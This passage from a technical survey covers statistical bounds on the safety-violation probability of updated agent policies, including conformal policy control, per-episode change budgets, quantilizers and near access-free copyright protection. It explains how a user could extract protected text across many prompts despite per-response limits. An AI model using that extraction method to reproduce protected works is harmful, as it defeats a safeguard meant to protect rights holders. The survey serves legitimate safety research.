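Almeida and colleagues instead keep every episode and treat the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the risk is above the target. Capital starts at 1 and grows when the weighted losses are lower than that hypothesis implies. If capital reaches 1/η, the developer rejects the hypothesis. In tests on synthetic fraud data and on images, this method was less conservative than rejection sampling. But if no violations occur, capital grows by a factor of at most 1 + 0.01/α^T per episode, so it again takes about 34 million episodes to reach ten million.

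The developer can do much better by weighting the safe episodes. The probability that π1 is safe equals the average of R over base episodes, with unsafe ones counted as zero. Capping very large weights can only lower this average, so the resulting limit on p1 is conservative. For the toy robot at T = 1,000, nearly all ratios lie between 0.7 and 1.4, and their variance is about 0.011. With 10,000 episodes and p0 = 0.0001, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, typically gives a limit on p1 of about 0.7%. At T = 1,000,000 the variance is about 67,000, and 10,000 episodes no longer give a useful limit.

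### Weighting states instead of histories

Another family of estimators avoids multiplying ratios over a whole history. Let w_t(s) be the probability that π1 is in state s after t decisions, divided by the same probability under π0. To estimate the expected cost at step t, the developer multiplies each observed cost by w_t(s_t) and by the ratio for the current action only. The state weights follow a recursion:

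w_{t+1}(s′) = average of w_t(s_t) × π1(a_t | s_t)/π0(a_t | s_t), over base episodes that reach s′ at step t + 1.

Averaging helps because many different histories lead to the same state, and their large and small ratios partly cancel. For the toy robot, all that matters about the past is whether it has already slipped. The weight of the "still safe" state is (0.99798/0.998)^t, which falls only to 0.98 after 1,000 decisions, while whole-history ratios over the same period range from 0.33 to 21,000.

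These estimators need more assumptions than importance weighting. The recorded state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If worn tires make the robot slip more often and the developer doesn't log tire wear, the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. The base policy must also reach every state that the new policy reaches, and the state must include whether a violation has occurred. In large state spaces, the developer has to approximate w_t with a function such as a neural network, and a confidence interval that ignores the approximation error is too narrow.

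This method helps little with a language model whose state is all the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the state's weight is again the product of all the earlier token ratios.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues use the base policy's data to choose how far a new policy may depart from the base policy, rather than to estimate the risk of a given policy. In their setting, the agent sees a context x, such as a prompt, takes one action a, and incurs a loss between 0 and B. For safety violations, the loss is 0 or 1. The developer sets a tolerance r for the expected loss and supplies an optimized policy π1, which can come from any training method and may be unsafe.

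The deployed policy gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of π1(a | x) and c × π0(a | x), where c is an adjustable cap. Suppose the toy robot makes a single decision, and the optimized policy hugs the edge with probability 0.60 and swings wide with probability 0.40, which gives it a violation probability of 0.012. A cap of 2 lowers the value for hugging the edge to 0.20 and leaves the value for swinging wide at 0.40. Dividing each by their sum gives the deployed policy's probabilities, 0.333 and 0.667.

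After rescaling, hugging the edge is 3.33 times as likely as under the base policy, so the ratio limit α is 3.33 rather than 2. At c = 0.444 the deployed policy equals the base policy, and at c = 6 or above it equals the optimized policy.

To choose the cap, the algorithm tries values from smallest to largest. At each value, it weights every calibration observation by the deployed policy's probability for that action divided by the base policy's. It then adds one imaginary observation, with the maximum loss and the largest possible weight, to stand for the next unseen decision. The algorithm stops at the first cap for which the weighted average loss exceeds r and uses the cap before it.

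Suppose the calibration data contain 1,000 decisions of the base robot, of which 100 stayed close to the edge and two ended in a slip, and the tolerance is 0.01. At a cap of 2, the two slips and the imaginary loss each have weight 3.33, for a total of 10. All the weights add up to 1,003, so the weighted average loss is 10/1,003, just under 0.01, and the cap passes. The largest cap that passes is 2.01, and the deployed policy's true violation probability is 0.0067. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the cap rises to 3.64 and the true violation probability to 0.0095.

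Starting from the most cautious cap addresses a selection bias. A developer who estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the boldest one that looks safe tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated. An earlier method, conformal risk control, avoids this bias when the loss can only move in one direction as the control parameter changes. That condition can fail here, since a larger cap may raise or lower the risk. Prinster and colleagues replace the condition with a rule that every smaller cap must also pass and a measure of stability.

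### What the guarantee covers

Their theorem assumes that the base policy's expected loss is at most r, and it limits the deployed policy's expected loss to

r + max(r, B − r) × s,

where s is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different observation is left out of the calibration data. This second term matters a great deal for rare events. With r = 0.01, B = 1 and s = 0.01, the limit is 0.0199, almost twice the tolerance. The cap can also depend heavily on single observations. In the example with 1,000 decisions, one slip instead of two would raise it from about 2 to about 4.

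The guarantee is an average over contexts and possible calibration sets. An average of 0.01 is compatible with a 10% chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a violation probability of 0.10. The methods that Almeida and colleagues study limit the chance of a bad calibration set, but they are more cautious. Prinster and colleagues also assume a stationary environment and advise recalibrating if the distribution of contexts begins to shift.

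The theorem uses exact weights, which take too much computation once the data come from several earlier policies. The practical algorithm treats those policies as one mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. If an action outside the sample has a larger weight, the check is less cautious than the theorem requires.

The agent can act without computing the rescaled probabilities. It draws an action from π1, accepts it with probability c × π0/π1 (limited to 1), and draws again after a rejection. In the toy example with a cap of 2, it accepts 60% of its draws. When the cap is small, it can be more efficient to draw from π0 and accept with probability π1/(c × π0), also limited to 1. This procedure can make an unsafe optimized policy safe enough to deploy by pulling it back toward the base policy, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that someone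 else has already trained.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the extended version of conformal risk control with the policy unchanged. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into claims. The method chose a confidence threshold for keeping claims so that the expected fraction of false ones stayed below a target. Over 25 random splits of the data, average false-claim rates stayed at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two other methods.

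In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training set, using data on robot arms, airfoil noise and healthcare use. It favored records whose predictions were most uncertain, and these tended to break an artificial feasibility rule. With a tolerance of 0.2, policy control held the violation rate at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control.

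The third experiment is the closest to a language-model agent. A model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules, and an infeasible sequence counted as a violation. The researchers trained the model repeatedly on feedback about its own proposals. Without policy control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. With it, the share stayed near the chosen tolerance, and at tolerances above 0.6 the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

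These experiments show that calibration can steer a violation rate toward a chosen value through several rounds of training, but their tolerances of 0.2 and 0.6 are far above the rates required in a safety case. At a tolerance of 0.001, the imaginary observation alone would use up the whole allowance unless the weights in the calibration set added up to about 1,000 times the largest weight.

### When one action is a whole episode

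In the theory, an "action" can be a complete response or a complete episode, as in the 32-token experiment. The cap then limits the ratio for the whole sequence, and the formula no longer contains T. The horizon still matters, because longer sequences have more extreme ratios.

The amount of calibration data is the first limit on the cap. With 10,000 base episodes, a tolerance of 0.01 and no observed violations, the imaginary observation limits the largest episode ratio to about 101. If the policy spreads its change evenly over 1,000 decisions, the ratio at each decision can be at most 1.0046.

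Rejection sampling also needs many more drafts when responses are long. Suppose a typical long response has a log ratio of 20, so that the optimized model is e²⁰ times as likely as the base model to write it. With a cap of 100, the sampler accepts such a response about once in 5 million drafts. Most of the responses it accepts are ones the base model might have written anyway, so the user gets little of the new behavior.

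A language model can discard drafts before anyone sees them, but a robot can't discard an episode it has already driven, and a language-model agent can't take back a sent email or a file deletion. For these agents, the developer has to apply the cap either to single decisions, which brings back the factor α^T, or to complete plans that the agent draws up before acting, which leaves it unable to react to what happens along the way.

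### Repeated updates

Training usually continues after the first update. If each of m updates keeps the new policy's ratio to the previous one within α, the last policy's ratio to the original can reach α^m at every decision, and the bound becomes p0 × α^(mT). With p0 = 0.009, α = 1.01 and T = 21, the bound on the violation probability is 0.073 after ten updates. From the 23rd update on, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

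If the developer measures each new policy before the next update, the calculation restarts from that measurement. To keep the violation probability at or below 0.01 throughout, with the same α and T, the developer must certify that each policy's violation probability is at most 0.0081 before changing it again. With η at one in ten million, this takes about 2,000 episodes without a violation per update. The bound from the previous update covers the new policy while the developer runs these episodes.

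Each certificate has a chance of at most η of being false, so by the union bound, the chance that at least one of m certificates is false is at most m × η. With 1,000 updates and η at one in ten million, that bound is one in 10,000. The number of clean episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, so keeping the total chance of a false certificate to 5% over 1,000 updates takes 3.3 times as many clean episodes per update as a single certificate at 5%.

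The chances of a false certificate need not add up across tests if the developer stops for good at the first failure. Almeida and colleagues describe this rule, known as fixed-sequence testing, for a list of candidates in a preset order. A false certificate requires the first unsafe candidate to pass its test, which has probability at most η. The same argument works for successive updates if each policy is tested on fresh episodes against a fixed pass mark. In ordinary training, however, developers discard a failed update and try another, so each attempt adds another chance of a false certificate.

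Conformal Policy Control recalibrates at every round, using data from all the earlier policies. Its reference policy can be the original policy or the previous deployed one. If it is the previous one, the total change from the original can keep growing. Expected losses also add up across rounds. If each of 100 rounds takes one action with an expected loss of 0.01, the developer should expect one violation on average.

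### Expanding a safe set with one certificate

With a learned model of the environment, a single confidence statement can cover every update. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe and uses the data from each episode to narrow down the environment's possible dynamics. The algorithm adds a policy to the set if a nearby policy in the set has an expected cost far enough below the limit, even under the worst dynamics that still fit the data. The required margin depends on the distance between the two policies. Because this distance is measured from the nearest policy already in the set, repeated expansions can move far from the starting policies.

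The distance measures how far a changed action moves the next state, relative to the random noise in the environment. If the movement is small compared with the noise, the two distributions over next states largely overlap. The distance can therefore be used to compare deterministic policies, for which ratio bounds fail. Part of it still grows as T², where T is the horizon. If costs are at most 1 per step and a changed action can move the next state by up to a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation at every decision, this part is 0.44 at T = 21 and 10 at T = 100.

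The theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that expected cost stays within its limit in every episode, however many there are. Expected cost can exceed the limit only if the true dynamics fall outside the confidence region at some point, and the probability of that over the whole run is at most δ. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics. The number of exploratory episodes needed for a near-optimal result also includes a factor of T⁶, where T is the episode length, so episodes ten times as long can require a million times as many.

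As and colleagues tested a version of their method close to the theory on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Over ten episodes of exploration, it incurred no safety cost, while a variant that used only the average predicted dynamics did. For robots controlled from camera images, they used an ensemble of neural networks, after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which they did not require safety. Violations still occurred, but much less often than with the rival methods.

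*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search for the worst possible dynamics, which is usually intractable, with a finite number of random samples. A policy may run only if it meets a tightened cost limit under every sampled version of the dynamics. With enough samples, at least one is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics with probability 1 − δ. The confidence region contains the true dynamics with the same probability, so every episode meets the original cost limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

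The tightening is proportional to ζ × T², so an episode ten times as long needs a sample 100 times as close to the truth for the same tightening. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the state's dimension and the precision. If the exponent is 5 per dimension, for example, a 95% chance of one close sample requires 66,000 samples in two dimensions and 1.5 billion in four. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples worked in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

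They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tires, with 60 control decisions per second. The car began with a policy and a model learned from recorded drives. Across three runs, training improved its reward while collision costs stayed within the limit. A version that averaged over the ensemble had higher costs. The guarantee did not apply to this test because it used neural networks. The theorem bounds the expected cost per episode, which also bounds the violation probability if each step in the hazard costs 1.

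## Limiting the change over a whole episode

If the ratio at each decision is limited to α, the episode ratio can still grow to α^T over T decisions. Cloete and colleagues enforced such a per-decision limit on their simulated robot, and even with 21 decisions per episode it left the policy little room to improve. A developer can instead limit the episode ratio itself. The bound then no longer depends on the horizon, but the combined change across all the decisions in an episode has to stay within that one limit.

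### Projecting a policy onto the allowed set

In SPoRt, a neural network trained for speed proposes a distribution over actions at each decision. An optimizer then finds the closest distribution that respects the ratio limit, a step called projection, and the robot draws its action from the projected distribution. The limit therefore holds at every decision, even if the network has moved far from the base policy.

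Both policies draw the forward force and the turning speed from separate normal distributions. Take one of these, with standard deviation σ0 under the base policy and σ1 after projection, and let m be the distance between the two means. Cloete and colleagues show that the largest ratio of the two densities is

(σ0/σ1) × exp(m² / (2(σ0² − σ1²))).

With several action dimensions, the product of these terms must be at most α. "Closest" means the lowest KL divergence from the projected policy to the network's proposal.

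The formula requires σ1 to be smaller than σ0, so the changed policy must be less random than the base policy. If the spread increases, or stays the same while the mean moves, the ratio can grow without limit as actions become more extreme.

Narrowing the distribution and moving its mean both count against the ratio limit. In one dimension with α = 1.12, the mean can move by at most 0.11 base standard deviations, and moving it that far requires shrinking the spread by about 5%. For α near 1, the largest possible shift is about ln α base standard deviations. A more random base policy therefore allows larger moves, so Cloete and colleagues trained theirs to stay fairly random.

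A shift of 0.01 standard deviations requires an α of about 1.01. With p0 = 0.0001, the guarantee then lasts for about 920 decisions. For the same shift, the Rényi bound lasts for about 184,000 decisions if the spread is unchanged.

The optimization problem is convex, and a desktop computer solves it in milliseconds even with many action dimensions. If the solver fails, the robot can use the base policy for that decision.

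### Projected PPO

A developer with a good simulator can train the network there without any limit and add the projection when the real robot runs. Without a simulator, training has to happen under the limit. Cloete and colleagues wrote a variant of PPO for this case, called Projected PPO. The developer first picks α from the target for p1, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run PPO with the base policy's weights frozen, so that only the value network, which predicts future reward, learns.
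2. Start the task network as a copy of the base policy.
3. Run the projected policy for a batch of decisions and store its action probabilities.
4. Use the rewards to estimate each action's advantage under the projected policy.
5. Update the task network toward actions with positive advantages, clipping the ratio of its new probabilities to the stored ones.
6. Refit the value network and return to step 3.

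Standard PPO clips the ratio of action probabilities between the new network and the previous one. Projected PPO replaces the previous network in this ratio with the previous projected policy. This stops the network from drifting so far outside the allowed set that further changes would hardly affect what the robot does.

Each updated policy is projected onto the same set around the original base policy, so the ratio limits of successive updates don't multiply. The bound p0 × α^T holds for each training episode, however many updates came before it. Violations can still accumulate over training, which used 30,000 decisions, or roughly 2,100 episodes of average length. A bound of 0.1 per episode would permit about 210 violations.

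### Choosing a shorter horizon

The base policy trained with a cap of 100 decisions per episode, at a control frequency already cut tenfold. By the end of training it needed only about 14 decisions on average, so Cloete and colleagues looked for a lower cap. A lower cap reduces the exponent in α^T, but it also raises p0, because more episodes run out of time, which counts as a violation.

For each candidate T, they counted the recorded base episodes that would violate the requirement under that cap, used the count to certify an upper bound on p0, and calculated the α at which the guarantee reaches 1. The largest α was 1.246, at T = 21, where p0 was at most 0.009.

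Any episode still running after 21 decisions already counts as a violation, so the shorter cap doesn't hide later collisions. If the safety rule only prohibited entering the hazard, the developer would have to bring the robot to a safe stop at the cap, or the guarantee would not cover what it did next.

Selecting T with the same episodes that certify p0 slightly weakens the certificate. With 100 candidates for T and a one-in-ten-million chance of error for each, the union bound limits the chance of any false certificate to one in 100,000.

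### The reach-avoid experiment

Cloete and colleagues tested two task policies, with 1,000 episodes at each value of α. They trained the first in advance to reach the goal quickly while ignoring the hazard, and projected it only during the test. They trained the second with Projected PPO, separately for each α.

As the guaranteed limit on p1 rose to 1, the limit from the test episodes stayed near 0.025. A developer who chooses α = 1.12 accepts an elevenfold rise in the guaranteed limit, to about 0.1, in order to shorten successful episodes by about 2%, from an average of 14.0 decisions to 13.7.

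Much larger changes were safe when training took the projection into account. At α = 100, the formula p0 × α^T gives about 10⁴⁰, but the limit on the violation probability from test episodes was still 0.025 for the Projected PPO policy. Its successful episodes averaged 12.0 decisions, a 14% reduction, most of it reached by α = 10. The pre-trained policy got down to 11.3 decisions, but its average path crossed the hazard and its violation rate rose steeply. The 11.3 average includes only successful episodes, so it does not reflect the collisions.

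The two policies changed differently under the larger ratio limit. The Projected PPO policy mostly became less random, and its average path stayed outside the hazard. With two action dimensions, an α of 100 allows each standard deviation to shrink to a tenth of its original value. This raises the probability density of the favored actions by a factor of up to 100, but if those actions are good, the robot becomes more reliable. The ratio limit restricts this change just as it restricts a shift toward dangerous actions.

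### What 1,000 test episodes can certify

After 1,000 test episodes without a violation, the formula that certifies the base policy limits the probability of a violation to 0.016 with the same one-in-ten-million chance of error, or to 0.003 with a 5% chance of error.

At the stricter level, three violations in 1,000 episodes give a limit of 0.024 and four give 0.026, so the reported 0.025 corresponds to an observed rate of 0.3% or 0.4%. The base policy's limit of 0.009 corresponds to about 45 violations in 10,000 episodes, or 0.45%. The test limit is higher mainly because the test had a tenth as many episodes. The results are consistent with no rise in risk.

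### A budget for the whole episode

Suppose the developer gives each episode a change budget of B nats (units of natural logarithm). After each decision, the agent adds ln[π1(a | s)/π0(a | s)] to a running total L, which is the logarithm of the episode ratio so far. The total rises when the new policy π1 gives the chosen action a higher probability than the old policy π0 does, and falls when it gives a lower one.

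At the next decision, the new policy may raise any action's probability by at most a factor of e^(B−L), so the total L can never exceed B. If L reaches B, the factor is 1, and no action can be more likely than under the base policy. Since probabilities add up to 1, the agent must then follow the base policy for the rest of the episode.

Every complete episode therefore has a ratio of at most e^B. Since p1 is the sum over unsafe episodes of their base probabilities times their ratios,

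p1 ≤ e^B × p0

at any horizon. The policy now depends on the running total as well as the state, but the environment's terms still cancel from the ratio.

The agent can stay within the cap by mixing the trained policy with the base policy. If the trained policy's largest ratio in some state is α, the agent gives it a weight of (e^(B−L) − 1)/(α − 1), up to a maximum of 1, and gives the base policy the remaining weight. Suppose a robot would hug the hazard's edge 50% of the time under the trained policy and 10% of the time under the base policy, so α is 5, and the remaining budget allows a factor of 2. The trained policy then gets a weight of 1/4, and the robot hugs the edge with probability 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20, twice the base probability.

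The bound already accounts for the possibility that the agent may run out of budget in a situation that the base policy handles badly. For example, if the base policy reaches a narrow corridor in one episode out of 10,000 and always crashes there, p0 includes those crashes. With e^B = 100, the new policy can reach the corridor and crash in at most 1% of episodes.

### What the budget costs

With p0 = 0.0001 and e^B = 100, p1 is at most 1%, whether the episode has 21 decisions or a million. But B is only 4.6 nats for the whole episode. That is enough to make one action 100 times as likely, two actions each ten times as likely, or 46 actions each about 10.5% more likely. Divided equally over 100,000 decisions, it is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats per decision, which would let an action's probability rise from 0.10 to only 0.1000046.

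The running total allows much larger changes than equal allowances do, because increases and decreases partly cancel. The amount added to the total at each decision, averaged over the new policy's actions, is the KL divergence from the new policy to the base policy. Raising a probability from 0.10 to about 0.103 at every decision gives a divergence of roughly 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ each time, which on average uses the full 4.6 nats over 100,000 decisions. That rise is more than 600 times as large as equal allowances permit.

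For the toy robot's smaller shift to 0.101, the average charge over 100,000 decisions is 0.55 nats, with a standard deviation of about 1.05. The robot runs out of budget in about one episode in 9,000, so enforcing the limit hardly changes its behavior. Over a million decisions, the average charge would be 5.5 nats, and the robot would run out of budget and return to the base policy in about 73% of episodes.

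For the toy change at 100,000 decisions, the Rényi bound is 0.53%, below 1%, and it requires no enforcement. But it needs a limit on the divergence in every state, while the budget needs only the two policies' probabilities in the states the agent visits.

The limit also applies to events that the developer wants. If the base policy completes a difficult task in one episode out of 1,000, a policy limited to e^B = 100 can complete it in at most one out of ten, even if the trained policy would succeed every time without the limit. A larger budget raises the limits on successes and violations by the same factor. Keeping the 1% guarantee then requires a safer base policy, and each tenfold reduction in p0 allows only 2.3 more nats of budget.

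### Quantilizing plans and quantilizing steps

Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI presented as a design for "limited optimization", limits the change to ln(1/q). Whether that limit applies to each step or to the whole episode depends on what the design treats as one action.

Suppose an agent ranks complete 21-step plans by expected reward and draws one from the top tenth of the base distribution. No plan becomes more than ten times as likely, so p1 is at most 10 × p0. If the agent instead draws from the top tenth of actions at each step, each action can become ten times as likely, and the bound over 21 steps becomes 10²¹ × p0.

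To keep the total factor at 10, the step-by-step agent would have to draw from the top 90% of actions at each of 21 steps, or the top 99.8% at each of 1,000 steps, so it would barely select for reward. An agent that ranks whole plans can concentrate the same factor on the few decisions that matter most.

Choosing the best of N independently sampled plans gives a similar guarantee. A particular plan can be chosen only if it is sampled at least once, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most N times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 plans therefore keeps p1 at or below 100 × p0, whatever the selection criterion. The agent has to generate and score 100 plans for each one it uses.

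Whole-plan selection, like rejection sampling of whole episodes, suits agents that can finish their output before any of it takes effect. A robot can rank contingent plans, which specify an action for each possible observation, but the number of such plans grows very quickly with the horizon. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* therefore treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

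The factor also returns if the agent selects a new plan each day. When a single day's plan can cause a violation, the probability of one is at most 10 × p0 each day, so the expected number of violations grows at most in proportion to the number of days. But if a disaster requires a harmful plan on each of three days, it can become 1,000 times as likely, because the agent may choose each harmful plan ten times as often as the base policy does.

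### Near access-free generation

Copyright research uses the same kind of budget for language and image models. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model trained without access to a particular copyrighted work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k bits.

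If the largest log ratio between the model and the safe model is at most k bits, the model's probability of copying the work is at most 2^k times the safe model's probability of producing something similar by accident. This is the change-budget bound with B = k × ln 2. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 bits. The base policy here is a set of safe models, one for each protected work.

The bound is strong in this setting because copying requires many specific choices. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.1, it writes the passage by chance with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. A budget of 100 bits can raise this probability by a factor of about 10³⁰, to 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The bound is much weaker when a robot can cause an accident with one wrong turn, because the probability under the safe policy is far higher to begin with.

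Vyas and colleagues also prove a version for budgets measured in KL divergence, which additionally requires the log ratio to stay close to its average except with small probability δ. The copying bound then includes δ as an added term, which can be far larger than the rest of the bound when the violation is rare.

A developer can build such a model by splitting the training data in two, so that no protected work appears in both halves, and training a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If V is the total variation distance between the two models on a prompt, the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − V. The combined model divides them by 1 − V so that they add up to 1. Each output's probability is therefore at most 1/(1 − V) times what either model gives it, and the budget for that prompt is log₂(1/(1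 − V)) bits.

This budget can grow with the length of the output. If the two models differ by a total variation of up to 0.1 at each token, the coupling argument guarantees only that 1 − V is at least 0.9^T. At 200 tokens, the budget could then be about 30 bits, or a factor of 1.4 billion. Performance can also suffer, because each half-model learns from less data and the combination favors outputs to which both assign high probability. In tests on language and image models, Vyas and colleagues found no significant loss of quality.

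### Why one prompt's budget does not cover many prompts

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can still let a user copy training data word for word, because the budget covers only one response and a user can ask for many.

For example, suppose the safe model answers a certain prompt with k random bits, and the trained model answers with k particular bits of a protected work. The trained model's answer is 2^k times as likely as it was under the safe model, which is the most the budget allows. Each further prompt can retrieve the next k bits. At 10 bits per response, 1,000 prompts are enough to reconstruct a 10,000-bit work, although no single response contains a recognizable part of it.

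The same problem affects an agent that gets a fresh change budget for each episode. Over m episodes, the combined ratio can reach e^(mB). The probability of a harmful project that the agent can finish within one episode stays under the limit e^B × p0, but the probability of one that it can spread over many episodes may not. To limit the probability of these longer projects, a developer has to define the episode as the agent's whole deployment, which leaves even less budget for each decision.

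Cohen also shows that combining two half-models can fail on a single prompt. With some training algorithms, a prompt that contains only a work's unprotected ideas makes the combined model reproduce the work verbatim. The event bound still holds, so either the divergence on that prompt is very large or the safe model was already likely to produce the work. A developer therefore has to check k on each prompt.

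Cohen instead defines protection in terms of everything a user does with the model. If the user would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it, the user must also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. Differentially private training meets this definition if the training data don't contain several items derived from the same work. The developer uses the privacy budget once, during training, and further prompts don't use any more of it. However, that budget limits the effect of one work, while reinforcement learning changes a policy through the combined effect of many episodes.

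### Anchored Decoding

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) apply a budget while a language model generates text. Their main pairing combines Llama 3.1 70B, which may have memorized protected text, with TinyComma 1.8B, a small model that they trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the large model's that stays within a KL limit of the small model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions, and a quick numerical search finds the weight.

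The total budget is K = k × T, where k is the allowance per token and T is the maximum length, which was 200 tokens in the experiments. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the method carries their unused allowance over to later tokens. It also reduces the starting budget if the large model finds parts of the prompt much more likely than the small model does, because this suggests that the large model has memorized the source.

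He et al. prove that the KL divergence from the combined model to the safe model is at most K over the whole response. This bound alone only weakly limits copying. For the 200-token passage, which has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ under the safe model, an allowance of one nat per token gives K = 200. The kl inequality then permits the combined model to write the passage up to 44% of the time, because the bound applies to an average over responses.

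The algorithm is stricter than the theorem because it enforces the budget along each response as the model writes it. To copy the whole passage, the model has to cover every token with the same 200 nats. Its chance of success is highest if it uses one nat per token, which raises each token's probability from 0.1 to about 0.69. The probability of copying the whole passage is then 0.69²⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³². A variant of the method limits the largest log ratio instead of the KL divergence. With the same K, it limits the probability of copying the passage to e²⁰⁰ × 10⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹³.

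Neither version rules out shorter copies. If a token has safe probability 0.1, making it certain uses 2.3 nats, so 200 nats are enough to reproduce about 86 such tokens. The model would have to leave most of its allowance unused until near the end of the response and copy the passage there. If the developer keeps k fixed and allows longer responses, K grows with T, and so does the longest passage that the model can copy with certainty.

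To measure copying, He and colleagues used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They compared methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the safe one. At these settings, Anchored Decoding scored 0.53 for factual accuracy in biographies and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0, and the strongest rival method scored 0.44 and 3.77. Running both models made generation about 1.1 times slower. The variant with the ratio limit gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

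The simplest kind of budget lets the large model write freely until it has used up K, then has the safe model write the rest. In tests, this gave a worse trade-off than releasing the budget gradually. Copied passages tended to begin near the start of a response, where the simple version doesn't restrict the large model. A fixed allowance for each token, with no unused budget carried forward, also did worse than gradual release because it restricted the large model at tokens where a bigger change would have been useful and left budget unused elsewhere.

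## Using knowledge of the environment: recovery, intervention and certified safe actions

A change budget counts every action that the new policy makes more likely, including actions that have no effect on safety. Any bound based only on the distance between two policies has this limitation, because that distance doesn't depend on what the actions lead to. The bound must therefore hold even in environments where the first deviation causes a safety violation. A developer who knows that deviations are less dangerous in the real environment can rule those environments out and get a smaller upper bound on p1.

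### Recoverable and irrecoverable deviations

Suppose a robot is either on course or off course. The base policy never makes a wrong move, and the new policy makes one with probability 0.001 at every decision. The consequences depend on the floor:

- On a fatal floor, one wrong move takes the robot into the hazard.
- On a flat floor, one wrong move takes the robot off course. It stays there until another wrong move takes it into the hazard.
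- A sloping floor is like the flat one, except that an off-course robot has a 50% chance of sliding back on course after each decision without a wrong move.

The table gives the probability of a violation.

| Decisions | Fatal floor | Flat floor | Sloping floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 2.0% |

The total variation between the policies is 0.001 in every state on all three floors, so the coupling bound gives the same limit for each, equal to the values in the fatal floor's column. The maximum ratio and the KL divergence from new to base are infinite, so the bounds based on them give no limit.

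On the flat floor, any two wrong moves in an episode cause an accident, so the risk at first grows with the number of pairs of decisions, and therefore with the square of T. On the sloping floor, the second wrong move has to come before the robot recovers, which takes two decisions on average. The risk therefore grows only in proportion to T. More generally, if the robot always recovers within L decisions and an accident takes two wrong moves within that time, the union bound gives

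p1 ≤ T × L × ε².

With L = 5, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.5%. The recovery time replaces one of the two factors of T. Mixing-time bounds on average cost shrink for a similar reason.

Recovery can depend on the policy as well as the floor. If the floor is flat and the base policy steers the robot back whenever it is off course, further training could erase that skill. Ordinary test episodes might not reveal the loss, because the robot is rarely off course. The developer has to check that the new policy still recovers, or limit how much the policy changes in off-course states too.

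### Distance from a conservative policy

An agent can reach a state where no action is safe, such as driving at 100 km/h one meter from a brick wall, and checking only the current action is then too late. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) use this example in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* to argue that an agent should consider safety through the end of the episode. Their method, LoBiSaRL, measures deviations from a known conservative policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving at a low constant speed.

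Each state-action pair has a hidden safety score f, and the action is safe with probability e^f/(1 + e^f). The score is a weighted sum of m known features, and the algorithm learns the weights from yes-or-no safety labels.

Let x_t be a limit on the distance between the agent's action at step t and the conservative policy's action in the same state. The proof limits how far the score can fall in one step:

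1. The conservative policy moves the state by at most d. A deviation of x_t adds at most b × x_t to that movement.
2. The agent's own action changes by at most x_t + c × (the movement of the state) + x_{t+1}. The constant c limits how quickly the conservative action changes from one state to another.
3. The features change by at most a constant times the combined movement of state and action, and the score changes by at most √m times the change in the features.

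Mathematicians call constants of this kind, which limit how fast one quantity changes with another, Lipschitz constants. Adding up the steps from t to T shows that the score falls by at most

C₁ × [C₂ × (T − t) + (C₃ − 1) × x_t + C₃ × (x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T].

Here C₁ is √m times the constant for the features, C₂ is (1 + c) × d, and C₃ is 2 + b × (1 + c). The agent must keep its current score high enough to remain at or above a required level z after this fall.

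This bound adds up deviations instead of multiplying ratios. Suppose C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0.02 and C₃ = 4, the current score is 10, and z is 8. Over the next 50 decisions, the conservative policy alone could lower the score by 1. That leaves a margin of 1 above z, so the agent's deviations can total about 0.25, either at one decision or spread over all 50.

The horizon still matters. After 100 decisions, the conservative policy alone could use up the whole margin, so the bound would allow no deviations. A score of 8 also leaves a 0.034% chance of a violation at each decision, which adds up to about 1.7% over 50 decisions. The probability of a safe episode is the product of the probabilities of a safe action at each decision, but the theorem as printed multiplies the probabilities of an unsafe action, apparently by mistake.

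Data can restore some of the margin. Early in training, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the current score by taking the score in the initial state and subtracting the largest fall that past deviations could have caused. Once the learned model is accurate near the current state, it gives a tighter bound that doesn't subtract anything for past deviations. At each decision, the agent considers only actions that would leave enough margin if it followed the conservative policy from then on. If its preferred action isn't among them, it takes the closest one that is.

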